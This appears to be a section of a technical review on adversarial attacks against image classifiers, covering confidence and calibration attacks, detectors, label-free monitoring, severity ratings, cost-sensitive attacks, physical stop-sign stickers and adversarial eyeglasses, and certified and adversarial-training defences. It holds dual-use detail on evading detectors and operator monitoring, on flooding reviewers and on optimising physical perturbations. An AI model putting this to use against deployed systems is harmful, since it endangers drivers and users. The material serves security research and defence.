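### Automated detectors

Obadinma and colleagues tested whether three detectors could tell attacked pictures from clean ones on ResNet-50. The first estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the network's internal activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby examples spread out. The second measures the Mahalanobis distance, or how far that activity lies from what is typical of the nearest class. The third, SpectralDefense, separates the picture into coarse and fine patterns and looks for an unusual mixture.

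The table gives each detector's AUC, the area under a curve that plots its detection rate against its false alarm rate. It is the percent chance that the detector scores a random attacked picture higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect detection gives 100.

| Pictures and attack | Detector | Any wrong label | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, black-box | LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
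| | Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 |
| | Spectral | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-100, white-box | LID | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| | Spectral | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Traffic signs, black-box | LID | 86.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| | Spectral | 99.1 | 83.0 | 50.4 |
| Traffic signs, white-box | LID | 95.7 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
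| | Spectral | 99.4 | 94.8 | 99.0 |

The underconfidence attack was harder to detect than ordinary misclassification in every row, and in all six comparisons on a third dataset, Caltech-101. But the drop in detection ranged from 5 to 39 points. On CIFAR-100, the LID detector did little better than guessing against the black-box version, while on traffic signs all three detectors still found the white-box version easily. Obadinma and colleagues' description of calibration attacks as difficult to detect is therefore true of only some combinations of attack, dataset and detector.

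The white-box version was easier to detect even though it had a weaker effect. On traffic signs, it lowered the mean confidence from 0.980 to 0.752, while the black-box version lowered it to 0.591.

The payload may not explain the whole difference between the columns. Square Attack, the ordinary black-box attack, begins by adding a perturbation to the picture. Obadinma and colleagues removed this step from their versions because it tended to change the label. That initial perturbation may have been easy for a detector to recognise.

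The black-box overconfidence figures require even more caution because the median attack took only one query. Many of the "attacked" images must therefore have been almost unchanged, so the detectors had little to find. The white-box version ran for ten steps, and the spectral detector's AUC against it was above 90 on all three datasets.

Obadinma and colleagues also looked at heat maps of the regions that ResNet-50 relied on. The maps hardly changed after an attack, especially an overconfidence attack, so an analyst who inspected them would probably learn nothing. The evidence is a few representative pictures.

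An AUC in the mid-90s can still be too low for practical use. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked pictures and 5% of clean ones. If 10 pictures out of 10,000 are attacked, it flags 9 of those and about 500 clean ones. These figures also assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Detectors often fail against attackers who know about them. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study that broke all ten detectors it tested.

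### An operator watching accuracy

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that attacks on confidence can escape an operator's attention altogether. Applied to their example of the lender, the argument has four steps:

1. The operator monitors the model's accuracy and treats a large drop as a possible sign of attack.
2. Ordinary adversarial attacks cause such a drop.
3. An attack that changes only the confidence leaves every label, and therefore the accuracy, as it was.
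4. The monitor therefore raises no alarm.

The first step is the weak point, because measuring accuracy requires the true labels, and an operator who had them would have little need for a classifier. The second step is true if the attacker alters enough pictures, and the third is true of ACE by construction.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, confirms that methods based on error rates depend on true labels. In the lender's case, the true label is whether the borrower repays. The lender may not learn this for years, and may never learn it if it rejects the applicant. An accuracy monitor would therefore be slow to notice an ordinary attack too.

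### What an operator can see without labels

According to the same review, operators track quantities such as the model's confidence scores when true labels are missing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as near-real-time. The classifier produces a confidence score with every answer, so operators can see a widespread fall in confidence, or a rise in abstentions, long before anyone knows which answers were right.

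Some tools use the confidence scores to estimate accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, one such tool for medical imaging. The simplest estimate is the mean confidence, which equals the accuracy if the classifier is well calibrated.

On CIFAR-100, an operator who estimated ResNet-50's accuracy from its mean confidence would have got 92% before any attack and 47% after the underconfidence attack. The real accuracy was 88% both times. The second estimate would be badly wrong, but the operator would know from the drop that something had happened. After the overconfidence attack, the estimate would be nearly 100%, so the operator would think the classifier had improved.

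Confidence monitoring also misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes this problem for concept drift, where the correct answer for a given input changes and the model may stay confident in predictions that have become wrong. An attacker who makes a classifier 99% sure that a cat is guacamole also produces a high-confidence error.

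A third approach is to compare models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which monitors disagreement between models and needs no true labels. Marshall and colleagues recommend raising an alert when classifiers give very different results, especially if the inputs come from one user or a small group.

Researchers designed most of these monitors for ordinary changes in the data, such as a new scanner. The table below shows how each should respond to an attack on many pictures, but it follows from what each one measures, not from experiments:

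| What the operator tracks | Needs true labels | Confidence lowered, labels kept | Wrong labels at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No change | Falls once the labels arrive |
| Mean confidence or abstentions | No | Confidence falls, abstentions rise | Little change |
| Disagreement with another model's labels | No | Little change | Rises, unless the attack transfers |

When used on a large scale, confidence reduction may be the easiest of the three attacks for an operator to notice, which is nearly the opposite of Galil and El-Yaniv's conclusion. Their argument still holds for an operator who watches only accuracy.

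An attacker could try to keep the average confidence steady by raising some scores while lowering others, but there is little room to raise them when most are already high. With a mean of 0.916, raising a score to 1 adds only 0.084 on average, while the underconfidence attack lowers a score by about 0.45. To lower about 16% of the scores without changing the average, the attacker would have to raise all the others to nearly 1. That would mean altering almost every picture the system receives, and a chart of the individual scores would still show an unusual cluster near 0.5.

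A fall in confidence also doesn't identify its cause, since fog or a dirty lens could produce one. In their checklist for security reviews, Marshall and colleagues ask whether the team could find out why confidence had suddenly dropped and which data caused it, which covers confidence reduction. They also ask how the team would know if the outputs were wrong but nobody was reporting errors, which covers confident misclassification.

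### The user of the output

A user who sees only labels can't notice confidence reduction. Users who see confidence percentages often don't notice that the percentages are wrong either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found this in two experiments without an attacker, reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants first guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

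The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, with 42 people per group, only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most of the others thought the confidence was about right, and trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups.

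In the second experiment, Li and colleagues gave new participants feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's overall performance, and also told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. The shares who recognised the problem rose to 76.2% and 73.8%, but this doesn't show that people can recognise it from feedback alone. About a quarter gave the wrong answer even after being told.

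These shifts were only ten points, but the underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 lowered average confidence by 45 points, which a regular user might well notice. An attack on a single picture would be harder to spot, because one low score looks like an ordinary difficult case.

Users can notice a misclassification more easily if they can see the picture and know what it shows. Whether they notice then depends heavily on the wrong label. Anyone would question "fire truck" as the label for a dog, but few people can tell two similar breeds apart. Untargeted attacks usually produce a label similar to the correct one, so their errors often look plausible to a non-expert. A targeted attacker can also choose a plausible label, unless the attacker's purpose requires an implausible one.

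### One picture or thousands

An operator who monitors aggregate statistics can detect an attack on many pictures but not on a single one. Suppose a system handles 1,000 pictures a day and its confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The daily mean then varies by about 0.005 by chance. If the operator sets an alarm for a shift three times that size, an underconfidence attack that lowers each score by 0.45 must affect about 32 pictures in a day to trigger it. Under the same rule, a monitor with immediate access to true labels would need about 21 extra errors to detect a drop in accuracy from 95%.

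An attacker who wants one particular stop sign classified as "speed limit", or one forged document accepted, stays far below both thresholds. Such an attack has to be noticed by a detector that checks every picture or by a person who happens to look at the altered one.

If a system refers doubtful cases for human review, a confidence reduction attack can send a picture to someone who may recognise what it shows or notice the tampering. A misclassification attack can have the same effect. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a picture pushed just across the decision boundary may have very uncertain scores, so the system may refer it instead of acting on the wrong label. An attacker who wants to avoid review therefore has to push the picture further across the boundary.

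### Query traffic

An attacker without access to the weights may have to send many versions of a picture to the system before finding one that works. These queries leave a record even if the final picture looks normal. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) explains that attacks that use only the model's output labels often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Stateful detection looks for such sequences, whereas an ordinary detector judges each picture separately.

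A detector that checks only for similar queries raises false alarms, because successive frames from a security camera are also nearly identical. Lee and colleagues therefore added a test for patterns in the classifier's scores over time, which arise because an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. They expect the scores for ordinary camera frames to be independent of one another, although gradual changes in daylight could presumably create a pattern too. Their method detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. The best earlier methods in their comparison detected 97%, with a false positive rate of 42%.

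Lee and colleagues tested attacks meant to change the label. Confidence reduction can leave less evidence, since ACE and the underconfidence attack need few queries per image.

One of the older methods that Lee and colleagues describe might work well for detecting underconfidence attacks. It flags accounts that submit many pictures for which the top two probabilities are nearly equal, which is the result these attacks aim for. Overconfidence attacks instead widen the gap between those probabilities.

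Attackers can also leave fewer queries for an operator to notice by changing the image more, but this can make the attack easier for people to see. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) tested one query attack at several budgets, or limits on the size of the change. Raising the budget by 80% cut the average number of queries from 5,287 to 2,644, but the share of faces that people correctly judged as altered or unaltered rose from 47% to 61%.

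An attacker who prepares the picture on a surrogate network leaves no trail of queries, and Marshall and colleagues warn that the operator may then see no trace of the attack in the traffic. They make this point about source/target misclassification, the goal least suited to offline preparation because chosen labels transfer poorly between networks. An attacker who needs a particular label from an unknown classifier is therefore more likely to have to query it.

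### Attacks that work by being seen

Some attackers want the victim to notice. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes alert flooding, in which an attacker sets off so many false alarms that the analyst can no longer tell which alarms are real. The flood of false positives that Marshall and colleagues describe is this kind of attack.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists a version of this attack in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, describes attackers who send a system large amounts of junk data to increase the number of detections. Analysts then waste time reviewing and correcting the system's mistakes.

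Lowering the classifier's confidence on many images can overload reviewers in the same way. The operator will probably notice the backlog almost at once, but will still have to clear it. Marshall and colleagues suggest limiting the number of alerts from any single source. This helps if the altered pictures come from one account, but much less if they come from many.

Another entry in MITRE's ATLAS, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, covers attackers who degrade a model's performance so that people gradually lose trust in it. The victim may then spend money trying to fix the system while also doing its work by hand. Untargeted misclassification suits this purpose because any wrong label will do, but people have to notice the errors, and they might not notice one dog breed labeled as another.

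## What damage each goal does

Security teams can't fix every weakness at once, so they rank them by how much harm an attacker could do. Marshall and colleagues ranked the four goals this way for Microsoft in 2019. They rated targeted and source/target misclassification "Critical", comparing them to remote elevation of privilege, in which an outsider gains the powers of a trusted user. They rated random misclassification and confidence reduction one step lower, as "Important", and compared them to a non-persistent denial of service, which makes a system unusable only while the attack lasts.

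### Rating the goal or the consequence

Marshall and colleagues justify the higher rating by saying that the attacker now controls the model. They likewise rate targeted poisoning as Critical and indiscriminate poisoning as Important.

Controlling a classifier's output is often worse than disrupting it, but Marshall and colleagues' severity ratings don't fit the rest of their guidance well. They introduce these attacks by noting that the attacks don't necessarily lead to elevation of privilege. They also treat any scenario that could physically harm users as a catastrophic risk, and one of their examples is a self-driving car that ignores stop signs. Any wrong label that doesn't make the car stop could cause this, yet they rate an attack that accepts any wrong label as only Important.

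Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) also wrote a bug bar, a list for sorting reported security problems. Its current version has one entry for adversarial perturbation, gives no severities and refers readers to a newer classification. In that classification, Microsoft rates altered inputs by what they let the attacker do:

| What the altered input allows | Severity |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data or using that user's privileges, with no action by the user | Critical |
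| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click | Important |
| Influencing the output and nothing more | A content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

Microsoft's example is an altered picture that a classifier mislabels, and the severity rating doesn't depend on which wrong label the picture gets. A targeted misclassification that gives the attacker access to nothing is therefore not rated as a security problem, while an untargeted one that gives access to another user's account could be rated Critical. Confidence reduction may not count at all, because Microsoft's definition requires an incorrect output and the label is still correct.

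The newer scheme suits online services better than cars. A misread road sign would count as a content-related issue even if it killed someone, because it exposes nobody's data. Microsoft's test for poisoned models would work better here. Microsoft rates poisoning as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other people and Low if it affects only the attacker.

### The stop sign with costs attached

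In the road-sign example, the damage depends heavily on the system around the classifier. Suppose the classifier is in a car that acts on a label only if its confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise hands control to the driver. Suppose also that a handover causes 1 unit of harm. If the car acts on "yield", it slows down but doesn't stop, which causes 10 units. If it acts on "speed limit", it drives straight through, which causes 100. These harm values are invented, but the distances follow from the logits given earlier.

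| Attacker's budget | Most harmful output within reach | What the car does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | "Stop", accepted | Stops | 0 |
| 0.21 to 0.38 | Any label with confidence below 0.6 | Asks the driver to take over | 1 |
| 0.38 to 0.91 | "Yield", accepted | Slows without stopping | 10 |
| 0.91 or more | "Speed limit", accepted | Drives through | 100 |

The label changes from "stop" to "yield" at 0.30, but the car's response in the table stays the same. The confidence is only about one half, so the car asks the driver to take over, as it does under confidence reduction. A researcher testing the classifier alone would record a successful misclassification.

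The harm jumps when confidence in the wrong label reaches 0.38, which is high enough for the car to act on that label. Between 0.30 and 0.38, the attacker is raising the confidence of an error. This is an overconfidence attack, which isn't among the four goals that Marshall and colleagues rate.

An attacker can also do less harm by choosing the more highly rated goal. With a budget of 0.85, the attacker can force "speed limit" with a confidence of only about 0.51, so the car hands over to the driver, and the damage is 1. The same budget would have been more than enough to make the car accept "yield", for a damage of 10.

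The ranking would change with a different car. If the car had no driver and braked hard whenever confidence was low, a low-confidence answer in heavy traffic might do 20 units of damage. An attacker with a budget below 0.91 would then do the most damage by reducing confidence. If the car acted on every label regardless of confidence, confidence reduction would do no damage.

Microsoft's 2019 ranking is easier to defend as a ranking of attackers' abilities than of individual attacks. Someone who can force any label at any confidence can also cause every other outcome in the table, so that ability is at least as dangerous as the others in any system. Whether a particular targeted attack does more harm than a particular untargeted one depends on what the system does with the output.

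### Attacks that aim at the victim's costs

An attacker who knows the costs can aim at them directly. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, start from a cost matrix, a table with the cost $c_{AB}$ of answering $A$ when the truth is $B$. The expected cost of answering $A$ is

$$E_A(x) = \sum_B c_{AB}\, p_B(x)$$

where $p_B(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $B$. A cost-sensitive classifier outputs the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one.

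Suppose the only labels are "stop" and "speed limit", and that driving through a stop sign does 100 units of damage while stopping needlessly does 2. A cost-sensitive classifier then outputs "speed limit" only when its probability is above 100/102, or about 98%. This makes the dangerous error much harder to cause, but an attacker can now make cars stop at a real speed limit sign by raising the probability of "stop" to only about 2%.

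The attack that Hartnett and colleagues propose maximises $\min_A E_A(x')$, the expected cost of the cheapest answer. It doesn't use the true label. They tested it on ImageNet after dividing the labels at random into 100 "sensitive" classes, which stand for things like malignant tumours, and 900 others. Mistaking a sensitive class for an insensitive one cost 200, the reverse cost 5, and errors within a group cost 1 or 2. The network had training to resist attack, and the attacker had a budget of 16 brightness levels and ten steps. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the average cost per picture:

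| Attack | Ordinary predictions | Cost-sensitive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3%, 6.47 | 61.2%, 2.38 |
| Random target label | 57.0%, 8.44 | 41.4%, 2.94 |
| Costly target label | 56.9%, 8.45 | 41.0%, 2.98 |
| Raising the lowest expected cost | 60.1%, 13.94 | 49.2%, 3.50 |

The new attack caused fewer errors than the targeted attacks, but its errors were much more damaging. Judging by the averages, the ordinary classifier mistook 25% to 31% of sensitive pictures for insensitive ones before the attack and 61% to 68% afterwards.

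This happens because the attack pushes every picture towards the point where all answers have about the same expected cost. With these values, that point is where the sensitive classes together hold about 2% of the probability. To reach it, a sensitive picture has to have nearly all its probability moved to insensitive labels, which is the error with a cost of 200, while an insensitive picture can keep its correct label. The same objective therefore causes misclassification on some pictures and little more than a slight loss of confidence on others.

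Aiming at costly targets did no more damage than aiming at random ones in this test, probably because ten steps were too few to reach the costly targets. When Hartnett and colleagues allowed more steps, aiming at costly targets did more damage in every comparison. The new attack kept a large lead against ordinary predictions but lost some of its advantage against cost-sensitive ones.

Hartnett and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the cost matrix and gains whatever the victim loses. The second assumption fits a saboteur better than a thief, who wants money and has no reason to cause further damage. They chose the costs arbitrarily and acknowledge that real organisations may struggle to quantify theirs.

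### Guarding against the expensive errors

A defender can use the cost matrix too. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, train a network to classify ordinary pictures correctly and to make costly label changes provably impossible within the budget. The training weights each change by its cost and ignores harmless ones.

On handwritten digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, they compared this with training that treats all errors alike. The table gives the share of pictures for which they could not rule out a costly error:

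| Errors that matter | All errors treated alike | Only these errors count |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 becomes a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit becomes a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs of digits | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| Any error on an even digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |

Accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. The benefit was largest when only a few kinds of error mattered, presumably because the network could be less robust to the others. This makes the method most useful to a defender who knows which label an attacker would want.

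Zhang and Evans also imagined a cheque forger who wants digits to become larger, and set the cost to the square of the increase. Their training cut the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947. For each picture, though, they add up the costs of all the wrong labels they can't rule out. An attacker gets only one label per picture, so the largest of those costs would better measure the possible damage. A real forger's gain would also depend on the digit's position in the amount.

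The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 baseline mislabelled 31.8% of ordinary pictures. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) has the same goal but proves robustness with a method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture. It tests this method on medical images as well as standard benchmarks.

### Altered road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) carried out a targeted attack by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Stickers made for a second network worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames.

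A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, so the researchers optimised one pattern over many photographs of the sign. To find where to put the stickers, they first let the changes cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few places. They then designed stickers for the places where the changes gathered, shaped to look like graffiti, with a further penalty on colours a printer can't reproduce.

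Eykholt and colleagues had white-box access to their networks, which received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car first has to find the sign in the scene with a program called a detector. Critics responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector.

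Commercial cars have proved much harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. Hiding attacks stop a system from detecting a sign, so they resemble untargeted misclassification. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

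Wang and colleagues' versions of the attacks worked about as well as the originals or better on the academic models, so poor copies don't explain the difference. The two combinations that worked on a car worked every time, so a driver with a vulnerable car model could still be at risk.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. An appearing attack, which makes the system detect a sign of the attacker's choice, has to succeed only once.

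Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. A hiding attack that works 85% of the time at each moment has a $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, chance of hiding the sign throughout. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so one that works 15% of the time at each moment has an 80% chance of success. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

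In a car that remembers the signs it detects, adding a chosen sign can be easier than removing a real one. An attacker who uses stickers to make a stop sign read as a speed limit sign has to do both. If the stickers fail in even one frame, the car may remember the stop sign as well.

### Faces

Face recognition systems classify images by person. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames for two kinds of attack. The system misidentifies the wearer as anyone else in dodging, which is untargeted, and as one chosen person in impersonation, which is targeted.

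Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of networks whose weights they knew, and each dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Their success at impersonating randomly chosen people varied more. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, and a woman passed as a male colleague in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. With later glasses designed for near-infrared cameras, dodging again succeeded more often than impersonation.

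Impersonation does more damage than avoiding recognition when the system protects something valuable. A thief who avoids being recognized by a stolen phone is still locked out, but one who impersonates the owner unlocks it.

Against a watchlist, confidence reduction can do more damage than misclassification, although Marshall and colleagues rate it as a temporary nuisance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes cameras that look for people banned from an area. If the list contains only banned people, an intruder mistaken for someone else on it still sets off the alarm. To avoid the alarm, the intruder needs every name to stay below the system's confidence threshold, and can do this by lowering the confidence of the correct match without making another name more likely.

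### When people rely on the confidence

A false confidence score usually causes harm by influencing a person's decision. Obadinma and colleagues give examples such as software that marks chest X-rays as normal with high confidence and a child-abuse hotline where staff weigh a risk score alongside other information.

Whether lowering or raising confidence does more harm depends on how serious a mistake is. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, an attacker who lowers the confidence of correct predictions adds 900 referrals. An attacker who raises the confidence of wrong predictions adds 45 accepted errors and removes 45 referrals. If reviewers catch every error they see, the two attacks do equal damage when one accepted error is as bad as 21 reviews. Raising confidence is worse in a cancer clinic, where a missed tumour is far more serious than that, but lowering it may be worse for a website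 that sorts holiday photographs.

An attacker who raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer may get a human reviewer to accept it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), cited by Obadinma and colleagues, found that users rely more on a model when it shows high confidence. In experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues, people mostly failed to notice when confidence scores were miscalibrated.

The damage to trust can also outlast the attack. Obadinma and colleagues summarise user studies by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in which a few confident mistakes were enough to reduce people's trust in a model and how well they performed with it. Correct answers with low confidence also reduced trust, though by less, and trust was very slow to recover. If users of an attacked classifier react the same way, "non-persistent" is the wrong description of attacks on confidence, because users may go on ignoring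 good advice after the altered pictures stop and the classifier works normally again.

These studies support the claim that false confidence changes people's behaviour, but none involved an attacker, so they don't measure how much harm a deliberate attack would do.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who might motivate this research and found some, but few resembled the attackers in the papers. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen to evade automatic copyright checks. Spammers put advertisements into images designed to get past filters. Hackers have also shown they could unlock a phone protected by Apple's Face ID.

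The pirates and spammers have an untargeted goal, because any answer except "copyrighted" or "spam" will do. Only the phone attack, which was a demonstration, needs one particular wrong answer. None of these attackers needs to make the change invisible. A pirate's viewers, for example, know that the stream is illegal and will put up with an odd border around the picture.

Gilmer and colleagues object to the usual research rules, under which the attacker is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that follow these rules, but found no real product whose attackers would have to follow them. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket can cover the number plate, whereas a human reviewer will probably see a plate that only the software misreads.

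The objection that attackers have simpler options applies most strongly to untargeted attacks, because there are so many other ways to get a wrong answer. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. With an error rate of 5%, that takes 20 pictures on average. This method doesn't help an attacker who needs a chosen label on a chosen picture, though even then there may be a simpler way, such as covering a stop sign with a picture of another sign.

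Their argument applies less directly to confidence reduction, since they assume that an attacker succeeds only by causing a labelling error. They add that their framework might be missing something important if an attacker could reach the same end without such an error. An attacker who wants to overwhelm reviewers with doubtful cases can do so without causing a labelling error, though blurred photographs might work just as well as carefully altered ones.

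Sharif and colleagues argue that an inconspicuous attack survives a casual inspection and lets the attacker blame chance or a software error. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers benefit from being harder to notice, but deny that they need to be. An inconspicuous attack could also last longer, since a knocked-over stop sign endangers every driver and someone will soon report it, while a sign that only software misreads could stay up.

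Hartnett and colleagues accept the criticism of small perturbations but use them for mathematical convenience. They consider this issue separate from their own question of how to include costs in attacks and defences. That seems fair, because a cost matrix works equally well whether the attacker changes a few brightness levels or the whole picture.

Goodfellow, who helped write the critique, disagrees with his co-authors that a defence should count as making a system less secure if it causes more errors on ordinary pictures. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He thinks engineers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect to face one.

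In one example, a defended model is the better choice if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold applies if all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

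## Whether a defence against one goal protects against the others

A defence that protects against untargeted misclassification also protects against targeted misclassification, because a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a wrong label. It doesn't protect against confidence reduction, because an attacker can lower the confidence of a correct answer without reaching the decision boundary, as in the road-sign example.

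A defence that keeps the confidence in the right answer above one half for every picture within the attack budget also prevents any of those pictures from getting a wrong label.

Preventing label changes within the perturbation budget does not prevent overconfidence attacks. If the classifier mislabels an image, the label stays wrong under every perturbation within the budget, and an attacker can still increase the classifier's confidence in it.

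### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that covers every change within a stated budget, including changes from attacks that nobody has invented yet. A label certificate guarantees that the label stays the same. Randomized smoothing, a common way to get a label certificate, adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs.

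The averaging limits how fast the output can change. Let $\bar p(x)$ be a label's average probability when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker makes a change of L2 size $r$, then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p(x)) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le \bar p(x') \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p(x)) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $\bar p$ is 0.90 and $\sigma$ is 0.25. The lower limit reaches one half at $r = 0.32$, so the label survives any smaller change. At $r = 0.25$ the label is safe, but its probability could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99.

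A confidence certificate also specifies those limits. Obadinma and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who compute certified radii for a smoothed classifier's confidence, and Emde and colleagues (2023), who extend the idea to calibration by bounding the calibration error an attacker can cause.

A certificate that protects a classifier's labels can hold even while an attack makes its confidence scores much less accurate, which is why an extra guarantee on confidence matters. Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Suppose also that its labels are certified against any attacker with a budget of 0.25. If the attacker could still lower the confidence of every correct answer to 0.61 and raise that of every wrong answer to 0.99, the ECE would rise to 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.45.

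Obadinma and colleagues computed Kumar's lower limit for ordinary pictures and for the same pictures after confidence attacks, and found no significant difference. The attacks did affect the smoothed classifier's accuracy, though, and the researchers consider such methods too inefficient and inaccurate to replace other defences. The limit is also guaranteed only for the average over noisy copies, so it doesn't protect an operator who uses the original network's confidence.

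### Adversarial training

Most defences come without a proof. The best known is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while they train it. For each batch of pictures, they run an attack such as PGD on the current network, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

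Adversarial training uses an untargeted attack, but it could in principle protect confidence too. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true label. If training reduced the worst loss within the perturbation budget to 0.1 for some picture, $p_y$ would stay at or above $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, for every perturbation within the budget. Real networks are far from this, since adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 still mislabel almost half of the pictures under strong attack, and a mislabelled picture has a loss of at least 0.69.

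Galil and El-Yaniv tested an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 against ACE, their attack on the ranking of confidence scores. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better:

| Attacker's access and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Black-box, 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box, 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
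| Black-box, 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| White-box, 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box, 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

They conclude that adversarial training does not significantly improve robustness to ACE. That seems too pessimistic for the middle budgets. With white-box access and a budget of 0.0005, the attack did only about a third as much damage to the adversarially trained network. The benefit disappears at the largest budget in each setting, so the training seems to increase the budget the attack needs without preventing it.

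One network is little evidence either way, especially one trained with AdvProp, a method from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that was meant to improve recognition rather than defend against attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training concentrates on high-loss pictures, which need large changes, and they suggest training on ACE itself or with smaller perturbation budgets.

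### Training on confidence attacks, and correcting the scores

Obadinma and colleagues tried a version of that idea. They trained networks only on pictures from their own white-box confidence attacks. They then compared this with other defences under the maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers the confidence of correct answers and raises that of wrong ones. The table gives the ECE of ResNet-50 after the attack:

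| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Misleading the attacker's queries | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Surprisingly, ordinary adversarial training, which defends against misclassification, protected confidence better than training against confidence attacks did. One likely reason is that the white-box confidence attacks were fairly mild, so the network trained on easier images than those in the test. But ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy more, from 88% to 79% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84% for training against confidence attacks.

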